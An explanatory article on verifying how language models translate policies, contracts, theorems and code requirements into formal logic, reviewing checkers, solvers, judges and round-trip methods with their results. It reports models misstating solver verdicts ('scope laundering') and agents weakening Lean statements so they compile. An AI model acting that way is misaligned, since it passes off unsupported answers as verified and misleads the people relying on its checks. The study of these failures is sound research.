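| "What's the weather like today?" "Sunny." | No translations | The policy has no variable for the weather |
| A very long answer with hundreds of claims about benefits | Too complex | The text exceeds the checker's limits |

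A satisfiable finding comes with one scenario in which the answer is true and one in which it is false. Here the two scenarios would differ in whether the employee works full-time, so the chatbot could change its answer to "Yes, if you work full-time", which is valid. The company's own software, not the checker, decides whether to send the answer, rewrite it or ask the employee for more information.

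Even a valid finding covers only what the variables can express. The checker can leave out a concept it has no variable for and still return a verdict, unlike a database, which rejects a query that uses an unknown column. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the checker may find the claim valid. It will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, but a program that reads only the verdict will miss this.

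#### A senior with $35.40

The solver is useful when rules interact. In a later version of the research paper, An, Bayless and colleagues describe a park where admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount adds a $10 fee, and there is a 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit in the low season, and a chatbot says this isn't enough.

The obvious calculation supports the chatbot. The discount lowers the low-season price from $37.50 to $22.50. The fee brings it to $32.50 and the tax to $35.75, which is 35 cents too much.

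But visitors can also buy credits worth a dollar each for 60 cents, and use them for up to half the price. Using credits caps the discount at 25%, so the price with the fee rises to about $38.13. The visitor pays $15 of this with credits that cost $9, and the rest in cash. That comes to about $32.13, or $35.34 with tax, which leaves 6 cents. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both dismissed the credits as more expensive and approved the chatbot's answer.

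The checker found the answer satisfiable and returned one scenario with credits and one without. That result is still too lenient, because the visitor can buy the credits and get in. The translation treats the number of credits as an unknown fact, when it is the visitor's choice.

### What agreement between translators is worth

If a translator turns "18 months" into 8, the solver will reason correctly from the wrong tenure. To catch such errors, the checker has several language models (three in the published tests) translate each exchange separately. It then uses the solver to compare the translations by meaning, so `tenureMonths > 12` and `tenureMonths >= 13` count as the same when months are whole numbers.

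The checker gives each pair of premises and claim a confidence score, the share of translations that support it. If two models translate the answer as "eligible" and one as "not eligible", the scores are 2/3 and 1/3. By default, all the translators have to agree. Otherwise, the checker reports an ambiguous translation and shows two competing versions and a case in which they differ. Other systems use the same comparison to choose a translation. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) describes some that take a majority vote, and one that has a language model choose between two translations after a solver finds a case in which they differ.

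How much this helps depends on whether the translators make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three translators is wrong on 10% of inputs and their errors are independent. All three are wrong on 0.1³ = 0.1% of inputs, and all three are right on 0.9³ = 72.9%. They disagree on the remaining 27%, so the checker gives no verdict on those inputs.

Now suppose that all three translators make the same mistake on 4% of inputs. For example, an employee might write "I've been here a year" after 12 and a half months, and every translator might write 12 months even though the policy counts part-months. Each translator is still wrong on 10% of all inputs, but only the remaining 6 percentage points are independent errors. On the other 96% of inputs, each translator is therefore wrong 6/96 = 6.25% of the time.

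| Outcome | All errors independent | 4% of inputs mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 72.9% | 79.1% |
| Disagreement, so no verdict | 27.0% | 16.9% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 4.0% |

The translators in the last column agree more often, but all three are wrong at once about 40 times as often. Adding more translators can't bring that rate below 4%. If errors were independent, the translators would produce a wrong verdict at most 0.1% of the time, because three wrong translations do so only if they match. Shared misreadings are much more likely to match, and we should expect language models to share a fair number of them because they learn from much of the same text.

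### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), the product announcement, doesn't explain how the company measured the figure in its title or on what data. The closest published match is a measure that the research papers call soundness:

$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong answers approved}}{\text{all answers checked}}$$

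An and colleagues measured it with ConditionalQA, a collection of questions about policy documents whose answers hold only under certain conditions. They kept 377 correct answers and made or selected 186 faulty ones, mostly by removing a condition, reversing the answer or combining contradictory answers. They ran each of the 563 examples three times, for 1,689 decisions. Nobody had reviewed the rules the software extracted from the documents.

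The table shows how many answers each method approved. The judges are language models that read the policy and decide directly, without using formal logic. SelfCheckGPT is an earlier method that compares an answer with other answers sampled from a model.

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Faulty answers approved (of 558) | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checker, three translators agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% |
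| Amazon's checker, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% |
| Amazon's checker, one translator | 317 | 27 | 98.4% |
| Three language-model judges agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% |

The 99.4% in the first row is 1 − 10/1,689, where 10 is the number of faulty answers the checker approved. It approved 179 answers in total, so about one in 18 of those was faulty. Its accuracy in the ordinary sense was 42.4%, because it did not approve most of the correct answers.

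A checker that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%, so An and colleagues also report recall, the share of correct answers approved, which is only 14.9% in the first row. They chose soundness because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely each one is to end in a wrong approval. That is reasonable, but the figure depends heavily on how good the chatbot already is. Two-thirds of the answers in the test were correct, and a correct answer can't be wrongly approved. If every answer had been faulty, the same checker would have had a soundness of 98.2%. Someone who has just received an approved answer will care more about the share of approved answers that are wrong, which was one in 18.

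The results group the other 1,510 decisions together as "not valid", so they don't show how many inputs got no verdict because the translators disagreed. Comparing one translator with three gives a rough idea. Requiring agreement cut approvals from 344 to 179, a drop equal to about 10% of all inputs. It removed 17 wrong approvals and 148 correct ones.

The same comparison tests whether the translators' errors are independent. One translator approved 27 of the 558 faulty answers, or 4.8%. If the errors were independent, all three translators would approve the same faulty answer about 0.01% of the time, and we would expect no wrong approvals in a test of this size, but there were 10. Shared misreadings or faulty rules could explain some of them. All three translators use the same policy model, so their agreement can't reveal a mistake in it.

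With a single translator, checking with logic was not clearly better than requiring three judges to agree, although the judges needed three times as many model calls. The judges used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, and newer models might do better. An and colleagues acknowledge that mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes chatbots really make.

An answer that fails the check need not go to waste. On policies from six businesses, which people had reviewed first, a language model used the checker's feedback to revise its answers. The share that the checker found valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. Within five rounds, 68.8% of the satisfiable answers became valid, but only 24.6% of those with ambiguous translations did. In the second group the fault often lay in the policy model, for instance in two variables with overlapping meanings, and rewording the answer couldn't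 fix that. (The checker itself judged the revised answers here, so these figures don't show how many were correct.)

### Reviewing an airline's refund rules

Bayless and colleagues also tested how much human review helps, using the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. Near its beginning is a broad rule that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Exceptions follow much later, including one for passengers whom the airline refused to let board. The software turned these into two separate rules:

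```
(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel)) (not isRefundEligible))
(=> (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING) isRefundEligible)
```

If a passenger is denied boarding and the flight leaves without them, the first rule forbids a refund and the second requires one. The checker reported the case as impossible and returned both rules, which showed the reviewers where to add the exception. People read a later exception as overriding the general rule, but in this kind of logic all the rules apply equally unless someone writes the exception into the general rule.

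Other problems were in the policy itself. It offers a possible refund after a delay of at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight also qualify. A translator can't resolve this from the wording, because only the airline can decide what it meant.

The review took several hours of work. Before it, the checker approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 faulty ones. Afterwards, it approved 20 correct answers and no faulty ones. The change is encouraging, but the reviewers had used about two-thirds of these tests while revising the rules, and with only 18 faulty answers, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be about 15%.

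Reviewed rules can also govern what an AI agent does. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that checks each action an agent proposes, such as a call to another program, against a reviewed policy before allowing it. Its guarantees also hold only relative to the formal version of the policy and to trusted inputs.

### Contracts and bridging assumptions

Lawyers often have to work out whether a contract supports a statement it doesn't contain word for word. *Know Your Limits* tests this on ContractNLI, a dataset based on 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a passage from an agreement with a hypothesis about it. The answer is "entailment" if the passage guarantees the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" otherwise.

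ContractNLI's original labels reflect how people would interpret the contracts. The researchers relabelled 400 examples by the stricter standard a solver applies, under which a passage entails a hypothesis only if the passage cannot be true while the hypothesis is false. They moved 89 labels from entailment or contradiction to neutral, and 18 the other way.

One passage limits the use of confidential information to the purpose for which it was disclosed. The hypothesis is that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. The passage implies the hypothesis only with the bridging assumption that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Without that assumption, the correct label is neutral, because a company could disclose a design for a trial that the agreement never mentions. The passage would then allow the recipient to use the design for that trial, and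 the hypothesis would be false.

The researchers also wrote variants of some hypotheses that didn't need the missing assumption, which brought the total to 610 examples. They tested five language models in several ways. In the simplest, the model read the passage and chose a label. In the other two shown here, the model first translated the passage and hypothesis into logic and was told to write out any assumptions. Then either the same model or the solver Z3 chose the label from the formulas. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 48%.

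| Model | Model reads the text | Model reasons over the formulas | Z3 decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Z3's low scores partly reflect broken code. Even after three rounds of repair, 28.7% of Llama's programs and 23.6% of DeepSeek's were unusable, and these counted as errors. Claude had no unusable programs, so its results give the clearest comparison. When Claude read the text directly, it labelled a neutral hypothesis as entailed in 20.3% of all examples. With Z3 this fell to 3.9%, while the opposite error, labelling an entailed hypothesis neutral, rose from 2.5% to 5.4%. Claude had filled gaps in the text with unstated assumptions, which Z3 could not do.

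Models also reported verdicts that their formulas didn't support. When told to decide by running the solver on its formulas, a model often skipped that step and answered "entailment" or "contradiction" where Z3 gave "neutral". The researchers call this scope laundering because it makes informal reasoning look like a solver's result. Its frequency ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding unusable programs lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%. An application can avoid this particular problem by running the solver itself.

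#### Returning all materials

Telling the translator to write out its assumptions can introduce new errors. For example, one contract requires each party to return "any and all materials" within a set number of days of a request. The hypothesis to check against it is that the recipient may keep some confidential information even after returning or destroying the rest.

The clause is about materials and the hypothesis is about information, so how one bears on the other depends on where the confidential information is held. If all of it is in the materials, returning everything leaves nothing to keep. If some of it is elsewhere, say in an employee's memory, the clause doesn't settle the matter. But the translation added several axioms that had no basis in the clause, about permissions, duties to return things, and obligations that survive the end of the contract. Z3 treats these the same as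 axioms taken from the contract, so its verdict can follow logically from the axioms without reflecting what the parties signed.

#### Who decides which assumptions to allow

The stricter labels may not be the right ones for legal work. Lawyers are supposed to bring background knowledge to a contract. For example, they generally assume that a contractual duty doesn't require anyone to break the law, even if the contract doesn't say so. Under these labels, a model loses points for some inferences that a lawyer would make, so the scores measure strict logic better than they measure legal skill. Even with explicit instructions, the annotators agreed on only 81% of labels, and they mostly disagreed about whether a hypothesis was entailed or neutral.

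The researchers propose using the solver's neutral results to ask a lawyer for help. When a result is neutral, the solver would look for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change it, and a lawyer would accept or reject them. In the example about permitted purposes, the lawyer would only have to decide whether the purpose of the disclosure is one that the agreement states. This is much less work than listing every background assumption in advance. The researchers haven't tested the idea, however, and the solver can only offer assumptions that something else has already put into logical form.

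### Leaving some clauses in plain language

Some policies depend on words that no formula can define. A website might ban posts that are hateful and threaten someone. A translator could create a variable `isHateful`, but somebody still has to decide whether each post is hateful.

Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, present Logitext, a language for policies of this kind. A person marks the clauses in the policy and writes the logic that connects them, but leaves the clauses themselves in English. In one example, a message counts as disruptive if

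$$C_1 \land C_2 \land (C_3 \lor C_4 \lor C_5).$$

Here $C_1$ means that the message addresses a group, and $C_2$ means that ethnicity, nationality or a similar trait defines the group. The last three clauses cover bias, violence and genocide. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".

To classify a message, a language model judges each clause and the solver combines the results. For "Americans love ice cream", the first two clauses are true, and nothing in the message suggests violence or genocide. Logic can therefore narrow the decision to $C_3$, which includes stereotyping, but a model has to judge whether the sentence is a stereotype.

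Logitext can also work in the other direction and write messages that fit a policy, which is useful for testing a moderation system. It does so in a loop:

1. Z3 chooses a combination of true and false clauses that satisfies the formula.
2. A language model writes a message to match.
3. A language model checks the message against each clause, and if any are wrong the model tries again, up to a fixed number of times.
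4. If it still fails, Z3 excludes that combination and chooses another.

The formula above allows seven combinations, because $C_1$ and $C_2$ must be true and at least one of the other three must be. One of the policies tested, on drugs, had 22 clauses, which gives more than four million combinations before the logic excludes any. Language models are worse than solvers at listing the valid combinations. On its own, GPT-5 missed over 99% of the valid combinations that Z3 could find. With Logitext, even the small model GPT-5-nano wrote valid messages almost every time.

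The results for classification are less impressive. Oh and colleagues first used only 12 examples per task, then repeated ten of the 15 tasks, those based on legal texts and general instructions, with 50 or 100 examples each. Logitext beat ordinary prompting with a few examples on seven of these ten tasks, but its three losses were large. On one task about companies' disclosures of their supply chains, it scored 33%, against 72% for ordinary prompting. Averaged over the ten tasks, Logitext scored 61.7% and ordinary prompting 64.4%. A third method, in which the model wrote Z3 code for the whole problem, averaged about 40%, so leaving clauses in English worked much better than translating everything into logic. The repeated tasks did not include the moderation policies, where Logitext had done best.

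Most of the method's failures came from misjudged clauses. The formula uses every clause judgment exactly as given, whereas a model that reads the whole text at once can get the right answer even when its reasoning is only roughly right. Some failures also came from lists in which the person marking up the policy had treated examples as conditions that must all hold.

Repeating a judgment doesn't help much. Oh and colleagues ran one small model 100 times on each message, and it usually judged a given clause either correctly every time or wrongly every time. Most messages had at least one misjudged clause. Many of these errors were harmless because the clause was one of several alternatives joined by "or", but an error in $C_1$ or $C_2$ can change the result on its own.

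Logitext therefore offers weaker guarantees than a solver normally does. Z3 still guarantees that the verdict follows from the clause judgments, but not that those judgments are correct. And `unsat` may mean only that the language model failed to write a suitable message within its allowed attempts, so there is no proof for a separate program to check.

A positive result is no more reliable, since it depends on a model's check of the message. One prompt that Oh and colleagues reproduce shows how this check can go wrong. The task was to write a text that didn't name a political party. The checking model recorded that the text did name one, but the reason it gave was that no party names appeared. It had apparently reported whether the text met the requirement instead of whether the clause, that the text named a party, was true. The loop then sent an acceptable text back for revision.

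*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) breaks a policy into narrow questions for small language models and combines the answers with ordinary Python code instead of a solver. The code can count events in a long conversation or choose the next question based on an earlier answer. To improve the program, a stronger model reads the full policy and labels new test cases designed to expose mistakes. Mazza and Levi give up formal guarantees so that they can handle policies that no solver could take as input.

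## Testing whether formal mathematics and software assertions match their wording

Mathematical terms have exact definitions, so a translator of mathematics rarely has to judge a word like "hateful". Programmers can be just as precise when they write assertions, which are conditions that code must satisfy. Translations in both fields still go wrong. Lean, the proof language used in the experiments on bending a specification, can check that a formal statement is well formed and that a proof establishes it, but neither Lean nor an SMT solver can compare the statement with an English sentence.

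### A theorem statement that compiles and is wrong

Textbooks often give the extreme value theorem in one sentence: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A compact set of real numbers is closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with its end points.) Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, compare three Lean translations of it. Slightly tidied, the correct one is:

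```lean
theorem max_attained {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by sorry
```

The first two lines contain the assumptions that the set K is compact and has at least one element, and that the function f is continuous on K. The last line is the conclusion that K contains a point x where f(x) is at least as large as f(y) for every y in K. The word `sorry` stands in for the proof.

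Now suppose that the translator swaps "there is" and "for every" in the last line:

```lean
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by sorry
```

This version only requires that for every y there is some x at which the function's value is at least as large. That is true of any function, because x can equal y. The statement compiles and is easy to prove, but it doesn't require the function to have a maximum, so a team that relied on successful proofs to catch bad translations would keep it.

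The third translation leaves out `hne`, the assumption that K isn't empty. Without it the translation is false, because the empty set is compact and has no point at which a function could attain any value. The English sentence doesn't mention this condition either, so a clause-by-clause comparison would find nothing missing. Everyone concerned takes the condition for granted, like the office's lunch break.

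Conventions in a formal library can also change what a statement means. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, discuss an exercise in proving that a matrix group contains the identity matrix. A matrix group here is a nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses. One Lean translation includes both closure conditions and looks right. But Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the translation without containing the identity. Three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

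### How many compiling statements are wrong

Zhang and colleagues took 227 statements from four university textbooks that have no official Lean versions. They accepted a translation if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two language models, scored it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. The gap is the share of statements whose translations compile but fail this test. All figures in the table are percentages of the statements each system attempted.

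| System | Compiled | Accepted | Gap | Confirmed errors in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover (prover) | 11.1 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Goedel-Prover (prover) | 20.7 | 6.2 | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer (translator) | 33.6 | 12.4 | 21.2 | 20.3 |
| Herald (translator) | 21.6 | 10.1 | 11.5 | 10.1 |
| StepFun-Formalizer (translator) | 20.3 | 13.8 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (general model) | 23.8 | 19.8 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
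| Gemini 2.5 Pro (general model) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Agent built on GPT-5.2 | 87.2 | 57.7 | 29.5 | 23.8 |

The first seven systems had one attempt at each statement. The provers did worst, often writing proofs or malformed code when the task was only to write a statement. The agent could get a draft from Herald, search Mathlib and the web, and run Lean to see its error messages.

Three people, working blind, reviewed all 67 of the agent's rejected translations, and a majority judged 54 of them wrong. So 23.8 of the agent's 29.5 points were real errors. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the other systems' rejections, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked its conclusions. On rejections that people had also judged, this review missed about one error in six.

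Lean's error messages help the agent produce accurate translations, but they also cause much of the gap between the number that compile and the number the judges accept. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, of which the judges accepted 45. With the error messages alone, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127, so the number that compiled but were rejected rose from 9 to 76. A model can remove an error by stating something easier, much as the repaired solver programs could run with a wrong constraint. When the agent had these messages and finished within two steps, the judges accepted 82.9% of its translations. After 19 to 24 steps, they accepted 11.5%. Hard statements take more steps anyway, so the repairs may not be the whole cause, but a long run is still a good reason to check the translation closely.

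Human reviewers agreed with the two judges on 67 of the 70 agent translations that the judges accepted, but considered 13 of the 67 that the judges rejected to be faithful. On a random sample from another system, the judges and the human majority agreed in 54 of 59 cases.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. Pairs of reviewers agreed on only 76 to 91% of that random sample, and Lean later showed that the human majority had accepted at least three wrong translations. One omitted the condition *a* ≤ *b*, without which the statement is false.

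### Judging better translators

Zhang and colleagues then tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt per statement and no tools. Their translations compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted translations for 83.3% of the statements from each model, which was 11.0 and 12.8 points below the compile rates. If most of the rejections of compiled translations were correct, as they were for the agent, the newer models still got about one statement in ten wrong.

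But when Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 rejected translations, they found translation errors in only 4. They attributed 32 of the rejections to the judge, 11 to a defective textbook statement, and 7 to both. Lean confirmed some of the judge's mistakes without relying on anyone's opinion, by proving that nine pairs of translations GPT-5.2 had graded differently were equivalent.

A judge can become less useful in this way without getting any worse. Suppose it rejects 90% of wrong translations and, by mistake, 10% of right ones. If a weak system produces 1,000 translations and 300 are wrong, the judge rejects 270 wrong ones and 70 right ones, so 79% of its rejections are justified. If a better system gets only 10 wrong, the same judge rejects 9 wrong ones and 99 right ones, and only 8% are justified. In general, the justified share is

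$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)f},$$

where *e* is the share of translations that are wrong, *m* is the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts, and *f* is the share of right ones that it rejects. Once *e* falls below roughly *f*, most rejections are mistakes.

If the translator is good, a team that sends every rejected statement back for repair may spend most of its effort rewriting correct statements. But a better translator also makes accepted statements more likely to be correct. In the example, the share of accepted translations that are wrong falls from 30 in 660 to 1 in 892. The judge can still rank systems correctly if it makes mistakes at the same rates on all of them.

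The figure of 4 in 54 is less certain than the agent's 54 in 67. No person checked these rejections, and Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed its own translations along with GPT-6 Astra's. Even so, allowing for the errors that this review tends to miss raises the estimate only to about five. (The textbooks are public, so both models may have seen the statements in training.)

### Translating back into English

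A round trip replaces the judge with a solver. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* describes the procedure for Texas statutes:

1. A model translates a rule into logic.
2. A second call, which receives only the formula, translates it back into English.
3. A third call, which receives only that English, translates it into logic again.
4. An SMT solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

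If they differ, a model compares all four texts, names the first step that went wrong, and has it repaired. With Claude Opus 4.6, 67 of 150 traffic rules passed at first and 128 after up to three repairs.

One of the researchers judged 25 translations of traffic and wildlife rules without seeing the solver's results. Of the 14 that had passed the test, 13 were faithful, but so were 8 of the 11 that had failed. In this small sample, failing the test was therefore weak evidence of an error.

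The method's weakness is that only the first step uses the original rule. Suppose a translator leaves Bob's appointment out of the request about Ann and Bob. The English version won't mention the appointment, so the second formula won't include it either, and the solver will correctly report that the formulas are equivalent. If the second and third steps work perfectly, every first translation passes, however wrong it is. The test mostly catches rules that are hard to translate in either direction, for instance because they contain exceptions or the schema lacks a term they need.

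Repair makes the pass rate harder to interpret. On the traffic rules, Claude blamed the last step in 55% of its diagnoses. Repairing that step changes only the second formula, so that it matches the first.

#### Comparing the English with the requirement

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses the original wording for its comparison and deals mainly with program specifications and theorem statements. Its example is a requirement to sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a verifier will prove that it does.

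Their tool, claimcheck, uses two models. The first describes the specification in plain English without seeing the requirement. The second compares this description with the requirement without seeing the specification. One requirement was to remove the front element of an array `a` and return the result as `c`. The specification, in a programming language with a built-in verifier called Dafny, guaranteed this:

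```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

The range on the left includes every element but the last, so the method removes the last element instead of the first. The first model described it as returning everything except the last element, and the second flagged this as contradicting the requirement. Hiding the requirement from the first model matters because a reader who expects the first element to be removed can easily miss the mistake. When Amster and colleagues showed the first model the requirement, the share of faulty specifications the tool caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

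The test of claimcheck used 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal texts in four languages. A third of the formal texts were harmless rewrites, so a judge couldn't do well just by spotting edits. Claimcheck's score, the average of the share of faithful pairs accepted and the share of faulty pairs rejected, was 87.9 to 93.1%, depending on the language. A single call to a model that saw both texts and had the same advice about rewrites scored 83.0 to 88.9%. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, a version of claimcheck that also showed the judge the specification scored within a point of the single call in every language. Keeping the two texts separate therefore seems to make up for a weakness that is much smaller in stronger judges.

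The tests were also easier than they might look. In two of the four languages, most of the faulty statements simply negated the correct one. A judge that compares a description with a requirement can infer what a common word implies, such as that sorting keeps every item, but nothing prompts it to check for a lunch break that neither text mentions.

### Testing what follows from a statement

Mohammad and Sheikh check a translation by its consequences. From the extreme value theorem it should follow that a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 has a largest value somewhere. Their method collects many such probes:

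1. Software damages the English sentence in a known way, for instance by dropping a condition or swapping "for every" and "there is".
2. A language model looks for statements that follow from the original but not from the damaged version, or the reverse.
3. A model translates these probes into Lean, and the software discards any that don't compile.
4. Lean spends up to 30 seconds trying to derive each probe from the translation under test.

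The more results match the predictions, the higher the translation's score. Translations with high scores are accepted, those with low scores are rejected, and those in between go to a person.

In a test with just over 2,100 pairs, the method caught 89.6% of the wrong translations and raised false alarms on 3.0% of the right ones. At the same false-alarm rate, a direct judge caught 63.3% and back-translation 58.9%. Software had planted the errors, and they were the kinds the probes test for, which probably helped the method. But it also did well on 384 translations written by a model. Its agreement with experts there was 0.77 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), nearly as high as the experts' agreement with each other, 0.81.

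The method has a logical gap. "If A then B" is true whenever B is true, so Lean could derive any true consequence of the real theorem from the trivial version too, by proving the consequence from scratch. For true theorems, the test therefore depends on the time limit. A probe has to be easy to derive from the right statement but too hard to prove without it in the time allowed. Mohammad and Sheikh expect better automatic provers to reduce false alarms, most of which came from proofs that Lean failed to find. But better provers would also prove more probes from scratch, which would let wrong translations pass. When Zhang and colleagues compare pairs of accepted Lean statements, they guard against this by requiring each proof to use the statement it starts from.

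The probes also come from a language model's reading of the sentence. If that model and the translator misread it in the same way, the translation will match the predictions.

### Training a verifier on reference translations

For Ann and Bob's meeting, a solver answers `sat` whether or not the formula includes Bob's appointment. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognize cases like this, where a translation produces the same verdict as a reference formula but differs from it in meaning.

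Each training problem had a reference formula, and Z3 checked whether other translations were equivalent to it. Given the problem and a translation, but not the reference, a language model then learned to predict Z3's result by answering "Yes" or "No". The training data included 732 reference formulas that software had damaged slightly, for instance by reversing a comparison, without changing the verdict. In use, the translation's score is the probability the model gives to "Yes".

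Singh and colleagues measure how often a randomly chosen correct translation scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would give 0.5. The trained verifier reached 0.961 on 950 translations written by language models. Excluding problems that had also appeared in training lowered the figure only to 0.955. In an earlier comparison on 488 translations, the trained model scored 0.950 and a round trip scored 0.578. A round trip would be expected to score poorly because its later steps never see the original problem.

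The verifier did much worse on some unfamiliar kinds of logic problem, falling to 0.642 on one. It also learns to predict agreement with a reference, which isn't quite the same as matching what the requester meant. Singh and colleagues had a panel of language models judge which of a set of disputed translations matched the problem's intent. An ordinary model judge predicted the panel's majority better than the verifier did, 0.778 to 0.679, though the verifier was far better at predicting agreement with the reference. If the people who write references for an office scheduler often omit the lunch break, a verifier trained on those references will tend to give lower scores to formulas that include it.

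### Deriving the readings from a grammar

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks a model's translation without using a language model for the comparison. It uses a large English grammar handwritten by linguists, and fixed rules turn each structure the grammar finds into a logical formula, similar to how LUNAR handled questions about moon rocks. A solver then checks whether the model's translation is equivalent to any of these formulas.

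FOL-Proof accepts both readings of an ambiguous sentence, while a check against a single reference formula would reject one of them. For example, "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book, possibly a different one, or that they all read the same book.

Clark and Katz's method judged every case correctly in a test of 2,000 long sentences, half of them paired with a formula that contained one planted error. The language-model judges were all small, and the best of them got 74.4% right. But Clark and Katz had to adapt the conversion rules to each collection of sentences, and they tested those rules on cases from the same benchmarks. The results therefore don't show how well the method would work on ordinary prose.

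FOL-Proof usually gives no verdict when it can't analyse a sentence completely. Clark and Katz used it to approve the premises and questions of three sets of reasoning problems before a program solved them. The program's answers were all correct, but it could answer only 25.5%, 70.2% and 56.7% of the questions, because one unapproved sentence was enough to block a problem.

A grammar can also permit a reading that no speaker would intend. FOL-Proof accepted "no A is P" as a reading of "some A is not P", so "some cat is not black" could mean that there are no black cats.

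### Running the code and asking a person

One can test a software assertion by running the code and seeing whether the assertion holds, which mostly isn't possible in mathematics. Liu and colleagues do this in Monty, a tool that translates English into assertions about Java code. In one of their examples, after a method inserts an element into a list at a valid index, the element at that index should be the inserted one.

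Monty first has a language model write five candidate assertions and discards any that don't compile. It then runs the method on many automatically generated inputs (fuzz testing) to see whether each assertion holds or causes an error. Separately, a model translates each candidate back into English and compares the translation with the original clause by clause, and Monty drops candidates with low scores. This comparison revealed a mistake in one candidate for the insertion method, which required the index to be less than the length of the list. The index can also equal the length, since a list of three elements, numbered 0 to 2, allows insertion at position 3, the end.

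People write assertions partly to find bugs, so an assertion that fails a test may be exactly what the programmer meant. Monty therefore keeps both the best candidate that passes the tests and the best that fails, and looks for an input on which they disagree. In the example, that input was an empty value (`null`), which one candidate didn't handle safely. The programmer then decides what should happen for that input, and Monty picks the assertion that matches the decision.

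With Qwen2.5-Coder, a small model, 91.6% of the assertions that Monty returned were correct, compared with 75.0% of the model's first answers. Almost all of the improvement came from withholding answers. Monty returned nothing for about 70 of the 416 tasks, and the number of correct assertions rose only from 312 to 315. With Claude Opus 4.8, on 96 tasks, the first answer was correct 87 times and Monty's answer was correct 88 times.

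Monty did worse when the English assertion was deliberately false of the code. With a larger model, GPT-oss, only 61.3% of the assertions Monty returned in these cases were correct. Models seem more likely to write assertions that fit the code they have just read, which is a problem in a tool for finding bugs.

The step that asks the programmer a question remains almost untested. In the main experiment, only nine of the 416 tasks for each model reached that step with a correct candidate still available. Software replaced the programmer and answered by running the correct assertion on the input. Its answers therefore always matched the author's intent, but a real programmer may never have thought about `null`.

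Asking the author of a requirement about parts of its translation goes back at least to nl2spec, a 2023 system that translates requirements into temporal logic, which describes how things change over time. According to Amster and colleagues, the system shows the user how it has translated each part of a sentence, and the user accepts or rejects each translation. This suits sentences such as "the red light is on until the blue light comes on", which Liu and colleagues quote. The person who wrote that sentence can clarify whether the red light then goes off, which the wording leaves open.

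### Where evidence about the author comes from

Several of these methods end by comparing two formal texts, which a solver or prover can do exactly. How much the comparison reveals about what the author meant depends on where the second text comes from. In a round trip, the second formula is derived from the first, so it adds no evidence of the author's meaning. Redundant translation, as in Amazon's policy checker, has several models translate the sentence independently, and FOL-Proof interprets it using different rules. Both can expose a misreading, but their only evidence of the author's meaning is the wording itself.

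Claimcheck and the probes in Lean use a language model's knowledge of what people usually mean by such sentences, and a trained verifier uses what other people wrote for similar problems. Both provide useful evidence, but about authors in general rather than the author in question. Fuzz testing adds facts about the code, which indicate what the author wanted only if the code is already right.

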